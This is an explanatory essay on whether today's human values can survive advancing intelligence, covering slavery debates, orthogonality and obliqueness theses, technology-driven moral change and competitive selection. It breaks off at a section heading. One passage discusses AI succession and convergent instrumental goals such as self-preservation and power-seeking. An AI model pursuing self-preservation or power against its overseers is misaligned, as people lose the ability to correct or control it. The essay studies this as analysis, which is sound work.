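# Can present human values survive a future shaped by growing intelligence?

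## What it would mean for present values to survive

Human values have changed over the centuries, and they may change again as technology advances and people build artificial minds that match or exceed their own. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how much of what people care about today could survive these changes. Some think intelligence and values are independent, so a very capable mind could go on caring about anything. Others expect growing intelligence to push all minds towards the same values. A third group takes a middle position, that more intelligence changes values but doesn't make them all converge.

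One example is a dispute between two Massachusetts judges over slavery. Samuel Sewall's *The Selling of Joseph* (1700), one of the first anti-slavery pamphlets in America, began from the premise that liberty is "in real value next unto Life". John Saffin had a personal reason to object. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society, he had hired out Adam, a man he enslaved, for seven years, promised him freedom in return for good behaviour, and then refused to free him. In *A Brief and Candid Answer* (1701), Saffin replied that an equal right to liberty seemed to "invert the order that God hath set in the world". He held that God had made some people to rule and others to be slaves for life.

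If Saffin could see the present day, he would almost certainly refuse at first to approve of its values. It is harder to guess what he would think after living here for ten years. The economist Robin Hanson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued over this kind of question in a conversation that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would, on reflection, come to endorse most of today's attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson replied that they would be bothered to see us neglect their gods, talk back to our elders, and care more about romance than about devotion to family.

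The same question applies to people alive now and whoever comes after them. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson expects that our descendants will soon hold values very different from ours, with or without AI. He includes machines among those descendants, calling future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). So "successors" can cover grandchildren, remote human descendants and machines. In this debate, though, *succession* means only the replacement of humans by AI as the main holders of power over the future.

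Sewall and Saffin were both Puritans in the same colony, writing within a year of each other, and they still disagreed. People in 1700 did not share a single set of values, nor do people today. Whether present values survive therefore has to be asked separately for each thing that many people now care about.

### Three ways for a value to last

Most people now profess Sewall's value, an equal right to liberty. It could survive in three senses: people could go on holding it, their successors could hold it whether or not any people do, or it could still shape what happens.

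People can hold a value that doesn't govern their society. Sewall believed in equal liberty in 1700, but slavery persisted in Massachusetts until the 1780s. The courts did free Adam, but his suit rested on Saffin's promise rather than on any general right. Something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. Hanson imagines improved descendants displacing older minds, who at best "retire peacefully to some margin" and live off their investments. People on that margin might still believe in equal liberty, while the successors who ran everything did not.

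Humans might come to accept slavery, or die out, while the AI systems that follow them still believe in equal liberty and treat one another accordingly. The value would then survive only among humanity's successors. A value could also keep shaping events after nobody holds it. For example, automated courts and police might enforce a ban on slavery that nobody has the power to repeal, long after humans and machines have stopped caring about equal liberty. This would be an extreme case of *lock-in*, a state in which particular values or institutions keep control for a very long time.

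Which of these a person should hope for depends on what they want. Someone who wants nobody to live as a slave has most reason to care about what actually happens. The automated courts will give little comfort to a person who hopes that their great-grandchildren will understand them.

It is also hard to say what counts as the same value. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, describes a ladder of abstraction. You might love one song but not mind its disappearance as long as people still like hip hop. You might not mind losing hip hop as long as there is music, or losing music as long as people enjoy something difficult and expressive. Hanson says he knows of no principle for choosing where to stop. The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom he was talking to, answered that you have reason to preserve whatever you do value.

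Whether Saffin's values have survived depends on how broadly they are described. He granted that all people descend from Adam and Eve, and that Christians should "do good unto all". Those broad values are still widely held, but his belief that some people are born to be slaves has nearly vanished. John Danaher makes a similar distinction in *Axiological Futurism*: people may stay committed to an abstract value such as justice while their concrete version of it changes, for instance to include progressive taxation. A claim that a value will survive means little unless it specifies how much of the value's detail must survive too.

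### Goals, beliefs and how they change

A *final goal*, or final value, is something that an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. Instrumental goals are more fragile in one respect, because they lose their point when they stop being useful. Mowshowitz suggests that an ancient Greek who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would happily stop on learning that it brought no practical benefit. Hanson replies that many attitudes to marriage, nation and death are not practical in that way, at least as the people who hold them see it. He adds that people often can't tell which of their goals are which, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make a profit.

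Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a *convergent instrumental goal* as an instrumental goal that is useful for a great many different final goals. The usual examples are self-preservation, resources and better reasoning. Definitions vary in scope. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes one from Leonard Dung that covers "a wide range" of final goals and situations, and another, which Richard Ngo and Adam Bales take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that covers almost any final goal. The same paper points out that an agent may pursue something useful without going to extremes. For example, most people want some money, but few devote their whole lives to getting it.

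*Intelligence* here means the ability to model the world and achieve goals across many environments. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word similarly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition here excludes wisdom and kindness, because including them would make it true by definition that intelligent beings have good values.

Decision theorists usually separate an agent's beliefs from its values using *expected utility*. The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds the results. Suppose a friend of Adam's is deciding whether to pay for his lawsuit. Winning is worth 10 to the friend, losing is worth −5, and not suing is worth 0. With a 60% chance of winning, suing has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, so the friend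 pays. If the friend learns that the judge is corrupt and lowers the chance to 30%, the expected utility falls to −0.5 and the friend doesn't pay. Only the friend's belief has changed, not the friend's values. If the friend instead valued winning at 20, the expected utility would be 2.5 even with the corrupt judge, and the friend would pay.

In standard decision theory, a person's beliefs can change without their values changing, and vice versa. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes this independence as a starting assumption of classical decision theory and disputes it for real minds. Much of the disagreement about the future of values is over whether beliefs and values are separate in real minds at all.

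An agent's values might also change when its *ontology*, its account of what exists, changes, because the agent has to express its values in the terms of that account. Saffin's values referred to ranks of people that God had fixed. If his account of the world improved until it no longer contained those ranks, he would face what researchers call an *ontological crisis*: his values would refer to things he no longer believed existed. He could drop those values or look for something in the new account to replace the old ranks, but the new account would not determine which he should do.

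*Reflection* is an agent's reasoning about its own beliefs and values, which may lead it to revise them. Saffin reflected in his pamphlet when he argued that if it was wrong to hold captives for life, it would be at least as wrong to bind fellow Christians as servants for seven or twenty years, which everyone allowed. He took this as a reason to accept both practices. A reader could follow every step and reject both instead, because the argument linked the two judgments without settling which one to revise.

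*Selection* can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind, because agents or practices that spread faster come to make up more of the population. Suppose two communities start at the same size and keep their own values, but one doubles every generation while the other stays the same size. After ten generations, the growing community outnumbers the other by 1,024 to 1, and more than 99.9% of people hold its values. All three processes can produce *value drift*, a change in values that nobody chose and that the earlier holders would not endorse.

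### Four theses about intelligence and values

The weakest of the four, *weak orthogonality*, is the thesis that an agent with any level of intelligence and almost any final goal could exist. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it as the claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one such agent. Bostrom's formulation is similar, with small exceptions, such as a mind too simple to contain a complicated goal.

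*Strong orthogonality* is the further claim that pairing high intelligence with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. To explain it, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering humans a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People who wanted the money would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. Under strong orthogonality, a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake need not be any more complicated or confused than those people. The claim does not imply that any mind could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

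Neither thesis is about how common such minds would be. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers easily move from thinking such a mind is possible to thinking it is about as likely as any other, and that defenders of orthogonality have encouraged this mistake with loose wording.

*Diagonality* is the thesis that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. *Obliqueness*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2024 essay, is the thesis that rising intelligence tends to change values without making them fully converge. Obliqueness is incompatible with both diagonality and strong orthogonality. It is compatible with weak orthogonality, because values can tend to change even if a mind whose values do not change is possible.

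The names are geometric. Bostrom draws intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles, with each point representing a possible agent. The axes can also be pictured as two arrows that start from the same spot. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so a step along the intelligence arrow produces no movement along the values arrow. If one arrow lies on top of the other, every step in intelligence is also a step in values. At angles in between, a step in intelligence is a partial step in values, and at 60 degrees it is half a step. The word "diagonal" comes from the philosopher Nick Land and fits Bostrom's original graph better, because a line there that ties each level of intelligence to a goal must slant.

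The picture is only a rough guide. Nobody has a unit for measuring values, and two arrows can't show whether different minds end up with the same values, which is the main difference between diagonality and obliqueness. Suppose two agents' values start ten units apart on a made-up scale, and both agents become much more intelligent. If intelligence has no effect on values, their values stay where they are, ten units apart. If diagonality is true, the gap shrinks towards zero. If obliqueness is true, both agents' values change, but some gap remains however intelligent they become.

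Weak orthogonality is only mildly encouraging for someone who wants equal liberty to last. It allows for highly intelligent successors that care about equal liberty, but also for ones that don't care about it at all. Strong orthogonality is better news, because intelligence itself would not harm the value. People would still have to give successors the right goal and keep it in place, which could be very hard. Bostrom warns that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a highly intelligent agent any particular goal. Selection could also favour agents with other goals.

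If diagonality is true, trying to preserve equal liberty would be pointless in the long run, unless equal liberty happened to be part of the end point. Otherwise, people could only accept the end point or stop intelligence from growing. If obliqueness is true, people could still influence the future, but they couldn't pass on present values unchanged. They would have to decide which features of equal liberty matter most, and accept that their successors will understand even those differently.

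### Whether change would be bad

All four theses are descriptive claims about what minds are or will be like, and Yudkowsky stresses that orthogonality in particular is not a claim about how things ought to be. Danaher makes the same distinction in the study of future values, separating how values are likely to change from how they should change. He notes that even a believer in timeless moral truths needs to ask the descriptive question, since people's awareness of those truths has clearly varied.

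Whether present values will survive is a separate question from whether they should. Saffin's belief in natural slavery has nearly disappeared, which we consider progress, though it was a loss by his standards. Hanson thinks that most people would have voted against most of the coming changes if they had understood them. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether they would have been right to. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues that people who warned against past changes often predicted the effects correctly, but that many of those changes were worth it anyway. He admits that he is judging by his own values and that the ancients might see our lives as greatly impoverished.

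Present people's rejection of a change does not reliably show that the change is bad. Some of them may resemble Samuel Sewall, who condemned slavery in colonial Massachusetts, and others John Saffin, who defended it, and it is not always obvious at the time who is who. Letting successors decide has the opposite problem, because almost any successors will approve of their own values. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can appeal to those instead, but must then explain how anybody would recognise them.

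Whether present values survive also depends on how much continuity we ask for. Danaher cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that we want the particular things we value to continue. In a comment on Scheffler, Seana Shiffrin suggests that we also want the general practice of valuing things to continue. A future whose inhabitants cared deeply about things that mean nothing to us would satisfy only the second wish.

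## What past technologies did to human values

History gives some idea of how much continuity to expect. Humans have twice changed their main source of energy, from wild food to crops and then from crops to coal and oil, and widely held values changed both times. Smaller inventions, such as the plough and the contraceptive pill, seem to have changed values too. But some values hardly changed, and people still disagree about which changes were improvements.

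### Energy and hierarchy

Most people today approve of democracy and gender equality, and disapprove of violence and inequality of wealth. As the historian Ian Morris observes in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), most people in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite. His explanation starts from *energy capture*, the food, fuel and everything else a society takes from its surroundings to live on.

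The way a society captures energy limits what kind of society it can be. Foragers live in small bands and can store little, so it is hard for anyone to grow rich or give orders for long. Farming supports far more people, on land that people can own and pass on to heirs, and large farming states need obedient labourers. Industrial economies need millions of people who can move between jobs and buy what factories make.

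On Morris's account, each kind of society rewards different values. Forager bands reward people who treat others as equals but are willing to settle a quarrel by force. Large farming societies reward those who accept rank and are slower to fight. Fossil-fuel societies favour equality more than farming societies do, and violence even less. People imitate those who do well, and groups with unsuitable values lose out to their neighbours, so the useful values spread. This is a form of selection, although it can also work through people noticing which values help them and changing their minds.

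As Ranalli (2016) explains in *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book, tolerance of violence between individuals falls as societies capture more energy. Tolerance of economic, political and gender hierarchy changes less consistently. It tends to rise with farming and fall with fossil fuels, but by different amounts.

A theory like this has to explain why arguments for equal liberty won so few people over for so long and then won over most of the world. It doesn't have to explain how Samuel Sewall came to make such an argument in a farming colony in 1700. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that governments abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun, because machines removed some of the need for slave labour. But abolition followed industrialisation only loosely. Slavery ended in Massachusetts in the 1780s, when most people there still farmed, and for decades afterwards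 the new British cotton mills increased demand for the cotton that enslaved people grew in the American South.

If Morris is right that equality spread because it suited societies that burn fossil fuels, it could lose ground when those societies find another source of energy. He draws this conclusion too, and thinks the values people now cherish most will very likely stop being useful.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, one of four critics whose responses appear in his book, distinguishes the values people happen to hold from real moral values, the ones they ought to hold. She argues that the values people hold can serve the role his theory gives them only if people take them to be real. Suppose a peasant obeys his lord because he thinks the lord has a right to rule. He would have less reason to obey if he came to believe that he thought so only because obedience suits societies that live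 on grain. Someone who believes in equality today is in the same position. Korsgaard also suggests a different history, in which people have a general ability to recognise what is valuable and the powerful in farming societies distorted it to suit themselves. The return of equality would then be a recovery from that distortion.

The classicist Richard Seaford objected to the book's slogan, "each age gets the thought it needs". He suspected that this is usually the thought the ruling class needs. Belief in hierarchy, for example, benefited landlords more than the people who worked their land.

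In his reply in the same volume, the author rejects Korsgaard's distinction. He thinks that values exist only as particular people hold them in particular circumstances, and that there is no truer set behind them. He also doubts that ideology could have fooled almost everyone for thousands of years, since people have enough common sense to notice when their beliefs are ruining them. This reasonably answers the suggestion that farmers were deceived, though a tenant might see that hierarchy harmed him and still have no better option than to live by it. It is a weaker answer to Korsgaard's first argument. A value's usefulness may explain why it spread, but a person deciding whether to keep it still needs some other reason.

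The theory also risks being circular. The Humanist's review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* quotes the slogan and adds "Tautology alert!" If we conclude that an age needed certain values just because its people held them, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. A proper test would predict people's values from their technology before looking at the values. This is very hard to do for energy as a whole, because foraging, farming and fossil-fuel societies differ in so many ways, but it is easier for a single tool.

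### The plough

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had made gender roles less equal. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes a lot of upper body strength, which gives men an advantage. Women can do more of the farming when the tools are hoes and digging sticks, and this work is easier to combine with childcare because they can stop and start. Boserup argued that in plough societies men came to work in the fields and women at home, and that people came to see this arrangement as natural.

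Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They took records of plough use from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation. They matched 7,612 present-day languages to those groups by hand, then used a map of the world's population to estimate the share of people in each country and district whose ancestors used the plough.

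The evidence supports the first step in Boserup's argument, that women did less of the farm work in plough societies. On a five-point scale of who did the work, from men only to women only, plough societies scored 0.88 points lower than other societies, which averaged about 3. The gap also appears today. The table compares places where everyone descends from plough users with places where no one does, after adjusting for income, ancestral climate and several other differences.

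| Outcome | Average | Difference with full plough ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force, 2000 | 51% | 12 points lower |
| Firms with a woman among the owners, 2003–2010 | 35% | 15 points lower |
| Seats in parliament held by women, 2000 | 12% | 5 points lower |
| People who agree that men have more right to scarce jobs, 1995–2007 | 46% | 19 points higher |

These differences are large, but the plough explains only a small part of the variation between countries, about 6% for women's employment. It can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used it.

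Societies that already kept women at home might have been keener to adopt the plough, which could also explain the correlation. Alesina and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They adjusted for rival explanations, including war, communism, oil, religion and the rise of private property, and the effect on women's employment stayed between 9 and 15 percentage points. They also compared women within the same district, using census records of about 4.5 million women in eight countries. Women from plough-using ethnic groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than women from other groups. The effect appeared in six of the countries, but not in Mongolia, where farming had mattered little, or in the Philippines, where the researchers couldn't explain its absence.

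To test whether the plough itself led to unequal gender roles, the researchers used differences between crops. The plough helps a great deal with wheat, barley and rye, which need large areas prepared quickly, but much less with millet and sorghum. The two groups are otherwise similar in their yields and in how people prepare and eat them. Soil and climate determine which of them will grow, and a society's gender norms can't change the soil. So the researchers predicted plough use from how well a society's ancestral land suited each group of crops. Societies with higher predicted plough use tended to have more unequal gender roles. The method assumes that the land affects gender roles only through the plough, which nobody can prove, but the result held after adjusting for rainfall, temperature, slope and soil depth.

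The evidence was weaker when the researchers used survey answers to compare districts within countries. The effect on attitudes to jobs fell to 10 points and was only marginally significant, and the effect on women's employment disappeared. They think this is partly because the survey recorded where people lived but not their ethnic group.

To see whether beliefs persist without the laws and industries around them, the study looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They grew up with the same institutions as their neighbours, and presumably very few had ever used a plough. Those whose ancestors used the plough still held less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. The researchers' explanation is that beliefs act as rules of thumb. A rule saves people from working out what is best in each new situation, so they can keep using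 it long after the situation has changed.

A technology's effect on values can therefore outlast the technology, by generations at least. This counts against a strict reading of the energy theory, under which industrial societies should have dropped the habits formed by plough farming once these stopped being useful. But old habits can also break quickly. In the United States, the share of women aged 35 to 44 who were in the labour force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970. Alesina and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that only history matters.

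### What has stayed the same

Some moral rules seem to exist almost everywhere, whatever tools people use. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. The researchers searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources, and found 962 passages that judged one of these behaviours. All but one of the judgments were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

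Curry told Quartz, in *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". This goes further than the evidence, because the study didn't find all seven rules in every society and wasn't designed to look for moral rules unrelated to cooperation. The rules are also so broad that both John Saffin and Sewall could have accepted all of them in 1701. Deference to superiors would have especially pleased Saffin, but the rules don't define who counts as a superior or who belongs to the group. The study shows that values near the top of Hanson's ladder of abstraction last well, but views on slavery, marriage and most other things people argue about are further down.

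In 2024 *Moral Universals*, by Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry, extended this work to another 196 societies, making 256 in all. They built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven rules and used a computer to count those words in accounts of the added societies. They again found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with small variations by region and by how people got their food. The variation by how people got their food leaves some room for the energy theory, which is mainly about how much weight people give to a value like deference. However, counting words is cruder than reading. It can show that an ethnographer wrote about bravery or property, but it is less reliable for showing whether the people described approved of them.

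Surveys measure much finer differences over a much shorter time. For *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike. Some social scientists had predicted that countries would adopt the values of Western democracies as they modernised.

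This counts against the simple view that wealth, education and technology lead everyone to the same values. It is only weak evidence against diagonality, because forty years is a short time and richer countries are not more intelligent minds. Countries with similar incomes did hold similar values, so some of the gap might close if incomes became more equal.

### How a technology changes morals

Danaher wants to study such changes systematically, and calls this study *axiological futurism*. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad. In his scheme, it lists goods and evils and the beings who matter, ranks both, and includes an attitude to take towards them, such as maximising or protecting a good. People can change their axiology by adding or dropping a good, including more or fewer beings among those who matter, or changing the ranking. The seven cooperative rules suggest that the list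 of goods is fairly stable, while the record on slavery and gender shows large changes in the list of beings who matter and in the ranking.

He aims to map the values that future societies could hold and the routes by which they might arrive at them, so that people can plan for several possibilities rather than a single predicted future. He complains that studies of future risks tend to assume huge changes in technology and almost none in values. Nobody can run experiments on civilisations, so the map has to be based on history and comparisons between cultures. He divides the causes of change into intellectual ones, such as noticing an inconsistency in one's own views, and material ones, such as a new machine, and expects that each usually contributes to the other.

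*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes how the material causes work. Two of its six mechanisms affect decisions. First, a technology can add options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body going after the brain had stopped working. This raised the question of whether they could use such bodies for organ donation, and led to a new definition of death. Second, a technology can change the downsides of a choice. Anonymous comments on social media have made rudeness much safer, and the norm of politeness has weakened.

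Technology can also change values by affecting relationships, in three ways. It can create new relationships, as when transport and telephones bring distant strangers within reach, and people then have to decide what they owe them. It can alter what people expect of each other. Research by the economist Jeremy Greenwood suggests that washing machines and other appliances gave women time for careers, and that others then began to expect them to have one. Critics reply that the machines raised standards of cleanliness and kept women just as busy at home. Technology can also shift power within a relationship. American car dealers used to mislead and pressure customers who knew little about prices, but became more honest once buyers could compare prices online and hang up on a dealer.

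The sixth mechanism is a change in how people see things. Ultrasound shows a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. Danaher and Sætra note that the effect depends on what the viewer already believes. The image may strengthen one person's conviction that the foetus deserves protection and lead another to think about preventing a disease by ending the pregnancy.

One invention can change values through several mechanisms at once, and its effects can spread to areas nobody had in mind. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Steinert and his co-authors, examines four episodes of radical moral change and also finds a variety of mechanisms. This makes it difficult to predict the moral effects of a new technology. Even when everyone knows what happened, it can be difficult to say what kind of change occurred.

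### Three readings of the same change

Contraception shows how hard it is to tell whether and why a technology changed people's values. According to figures that Danaher and Sætra cite, it cut the risk of pregnancy from more than 85% a year to less than 5%. Sex outside marriage, once shameful, became widely acceptable, even in countries whose main religions still condemn it. People may have kept their old values and applied them to new facts, their values may have drifted, or they may have corrected a mistake.

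People may have kept their final values and applied them to new facts. Suppose an unmarried couple gives a year of intimacy a value of 10 and an unwanted pregnancy a value of −50. At a pregnancy risk of 85%, the expected utility is 10 − 0.85 × 50 = −32.5, so they abstain. At 5%, it is 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5, so they have sex. Parents who wanted to protect their daughters from poverty could worry less for the same reason. On this reading, the taboo was an instrumental rule that people dropped when it stopped being useful.

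This reading explains part of what happened, but Danaher and Sætra stress that pregnancy was not the only reason for the taboo, which also applied to couples who could not conceive. The reading also does not easily explain why having children outside marriage later lost its stigma too, since contraception made such births easier to avoid but gave people no reason to mind them less. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade's argument that some people took advantage of the new freedom without using contraception, or used it and it failed, and that the stigma faded as more of them had children outside marriage.

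The lost stigma looks more like value drift. Nobody planned it, and people who valued chastity or marriage for its own sake would not have endorsed it. Hanson sees many modern cultural changes as drift. But some of the change was deliberate, since campaigners argued openly for contraception as a matter of women's freedom. It is also unclear whose endorsement counts. A clergyman in 1900 would have been appalled, but a woman expecting her ninth child that year might have welcomed the change.

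If people corrected a mistake, then the taboo was always wrong, perhaps because it punished women for something harmless, and the fear of pregnancy had hidden this. Van de Poel and his co-authors give this view some support. They argue that the pill disrupted morality partly by making people uncertain about what was right, which set off moral inquiry. People who inquire are trying to find the right answer, though they may not succeed.

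The same evidence often fits more than one reading. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, points out that technologies affect morals partly through concepts, and that the moral implications of "reproductive autonomy" became clear only as the concept interacted with new medical technology. This could mean that the technology helped people notice something that had always mattered, or that they developed a concept to justify what had become convenient. Danaher and Sætra don't choose between these readings, since they set out only to explain changes in people's moral beliefs.

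Experiments can show how one person's views change on reflection, but they can't show how a society's values would have developed without the pill. If the pill changed only the risk of pregnancy and not people's values, the old sexual taboo should return if contraception disappeared. But descendants of plough users kept their ancestors' views on women's work after they had left farming, which suggests that much of the new attitude to sex would remain. People may adopt an attitude because it suits their circumstances, and their children may then come to value it for its own sake. The first couples to use the pill may have changed their attitude only because the risk fell, but their grandchildren would defend sexual freedom even if the risk returned.

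## Competition as a threat to costly values, 1998–2014

Values can change because people change their minds, as attitudes to sex did after the contraceptive pill. Selection can also make a value nearly disappear while everyone who holds it stays loyal to it, if the value puts them at a disadvantage to rivals who don't hold it.

Between 1998 and 2014, several economists, philosophers and bloggers worked out how competition might eliminate leisure, art and love, and perhaps consciousness. Others replied that a patient group could put off pursuing these things until the competition was over, or that a strong enough authority could end the competition.

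### The cost of a day of rest

As Puritans, Sewall and Saffin kept the Sabbath. Suppose Sabbath-keepers own 99% of a society's wealth and people who work every day own the other 1%. Wealth grows in proportion to days worked, by 7% a year for people who work all seven days and 6% for people who rest on one. Children keep their parents' habits, and nobody converts.

At the start, the Sabbath-keepers have 99 times as much wealth as the others. For their share to fall to 1%, they must end up with one ninety-ninth as much, so the ratio of their wealth to the others' must fall by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If growth is continuous, this takes ln(9,801) / 0.01, or about 920 years. The groups have equal wealth after about 460 years. Only the gap between the growth rates matters, so growth rates of 3% and 2% would give the same answer. If the day of rest reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points instead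 of 1, the change would take about 9,200 years.

The Sabbath-keepers keep getting richer, but 920 years of growth at 6% would multiply their wealth by more than 10²³, which no real economy could sustain. Once all resources are in use, a group can grow only by taking a larger share of them, and the slower group may then lose in absolute terms too.

The calculation assumes that values pass reliably from parents to children, that the competition lasts for centuries, and that the cost stays the same. The first assumption matters a lot. If one in 200 of the seven-day workers took up the Sabbath each year, bringing their wealth with them, the Sabbath-keepers' share would stop falling at 50%, because converts would make up for the slower growth. At one in 100, the Sabbath-keepers would end up with almost all the wealth.

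A value must also slow its holders down overall for the argument to apply, and it is often hard to tell which values do. Rested people may work better, which might make up for the working time lost to the Sabbath. Many of the cooperative rules that exist almost everywhere, such as returning favours, probably make a group richer.

### A race to the stars

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applied this kind of selection to space colonisation. He wanted to know why astronomers had seen no sign of aliens. Some astronomers had guessed at the character of advanced civilisations. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that only peaceful societies would last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy. Hanson instead tried to predict what colonists would do without knowing what they wanted.

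In his model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars. The first seed to arrive gets the oasis, because it is hard to enforce property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The new colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. If it waits longer, it can afford more seeds, or faster and tougher ones, but it loses time. When there are plenty of empty oases, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

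G = resources at launch ÷ (cost of one seed × number of seeds launched per safe arrival).

The frontier moves at the highest speed colonies can sustain while each founds, on average, at least one new colony (G ≥ 1). If colonies there founded more than one each, some could trade a little growth for speed and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. So G is exactly 1 at the frontier. Each colony may launch a vast number of seeds, but on average only one founds a new colony.

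This leaves no resources for anything else. If a line of colonies spends 10% of its resources on music and keeps up the same speed, each colony founds only 0.9 new ones on average. After 50 generations, the line has shrunk to about half a percent of its original size. If the colonies save resources by flying more slowly, they fall behind.

The pressure also makes enormous spending worthwhile. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the journey. Hanson calculated that a seed able to penetrate twice as far through dust and radiation would have one chance in a million of surviving, so a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on it. The race could use up most of what the colonists find. Hanson expected few of them to stay behind the frontier, and those few to hurry to catch up. A region they had passed through might look much like our own surroundings,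 quiet and full of unused resources.

Hanson says his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones. Colonists' values must vary or be able to change, colonies must be free to act on them, and the race must last long enough for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his model has many generations because each journey is short. If ships could cross very long distances in one trip, there would be few generations and selection would have less opportunity to change anything. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Animals and plants coordinate only locally, which is why biologists can predict so much from selection alone.

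### Productive minds without joy

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered how competition could change minds. In one scenario, people who have moved their minds onto computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nothing conscious remains. In another, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and art because these take time away from work. Both societies could be extremely productive. Bostrom worried that activities we value may have spread because they helped our ancestors survive or find mates, and that they could stop being useful.

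He later warned against assuming that such workers would be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, he says that it doesn't matter whether you would be happy to work constantly and never see your family again. How people today feel while working is a somewhat better guide, though the new workers could have very different minds. They might enjoy their work, but if competition rewards only output, it would preserve that enjoyment only if it helped them produce more.

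Consciousness may be harder to lose. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the possibility that any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. If so, competition between capable minds can't remove consciousness, but nobody knows whether such minds must be conscious. Carlsmith is more doubtful that pleasure would survive.

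Human values might not survive even in brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains and so would start with those people's values. Employers would have a reason to copy the most productive emulations and alter the others, and making an emulation more useful may involve changing what it wants. Parents who could design their children might similarly give them a stronger work ethic than their own. Until now, each generation has inherited roughly the same human nature, which has limited how far values could change, but these technologies would remove that limit.

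They would also make the Sabbath calculation more realistic. A perfect copy would start with all of the original's values, whereas children often reject their parents' values. Copying could also be fast. If the gap in growth rates were 1 percentage point a month instead of a year, the slower group's share would fall from 99% to 1% in about 77 years.

### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander generalised the problem beyond space and computers. He uses Moloch, a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a symbol of destructive competition. He imagines rats that reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food is short, and then the rats that give up art to look for food outbreed the rest.

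He calls situations like this *multipolar traps*. Competitors who all want one thing can each get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Once one of them makes the sacrifice, the others must do the same or lose. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold the process back, but he argues that technology will weaken all of these. For example, an employer can't make people work without sleep, but software doesn't need any. (Nick Land also starts from Darwinian selection, but he welcomes where it leads.)

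*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that he would have much more reason for hope if he assumed they were only 95% selfish. A little generosity makes agreements easier to keep. However, it may also use up resources that fully selfish rivals keep for themselves, in which case those rivals could still outgrow everyone else.

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate two problems well enough. Coordination can solve the first, a wasteful race that everyone would prefer to stop. The seven-day workers might want a day off too, but fear losing business to each other. A law that closed every shop on Sunday would then leave them all better off, and colonial Massachusetts did have Sabbath laws. The second problem is a conflict with people who want growth for its own sake, and coordination can't solve it. If some people don't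 want to rest at all, they would gain nothing from the law, and the Sabbath-keepers could only impose it on them.

### Grow first, spend later

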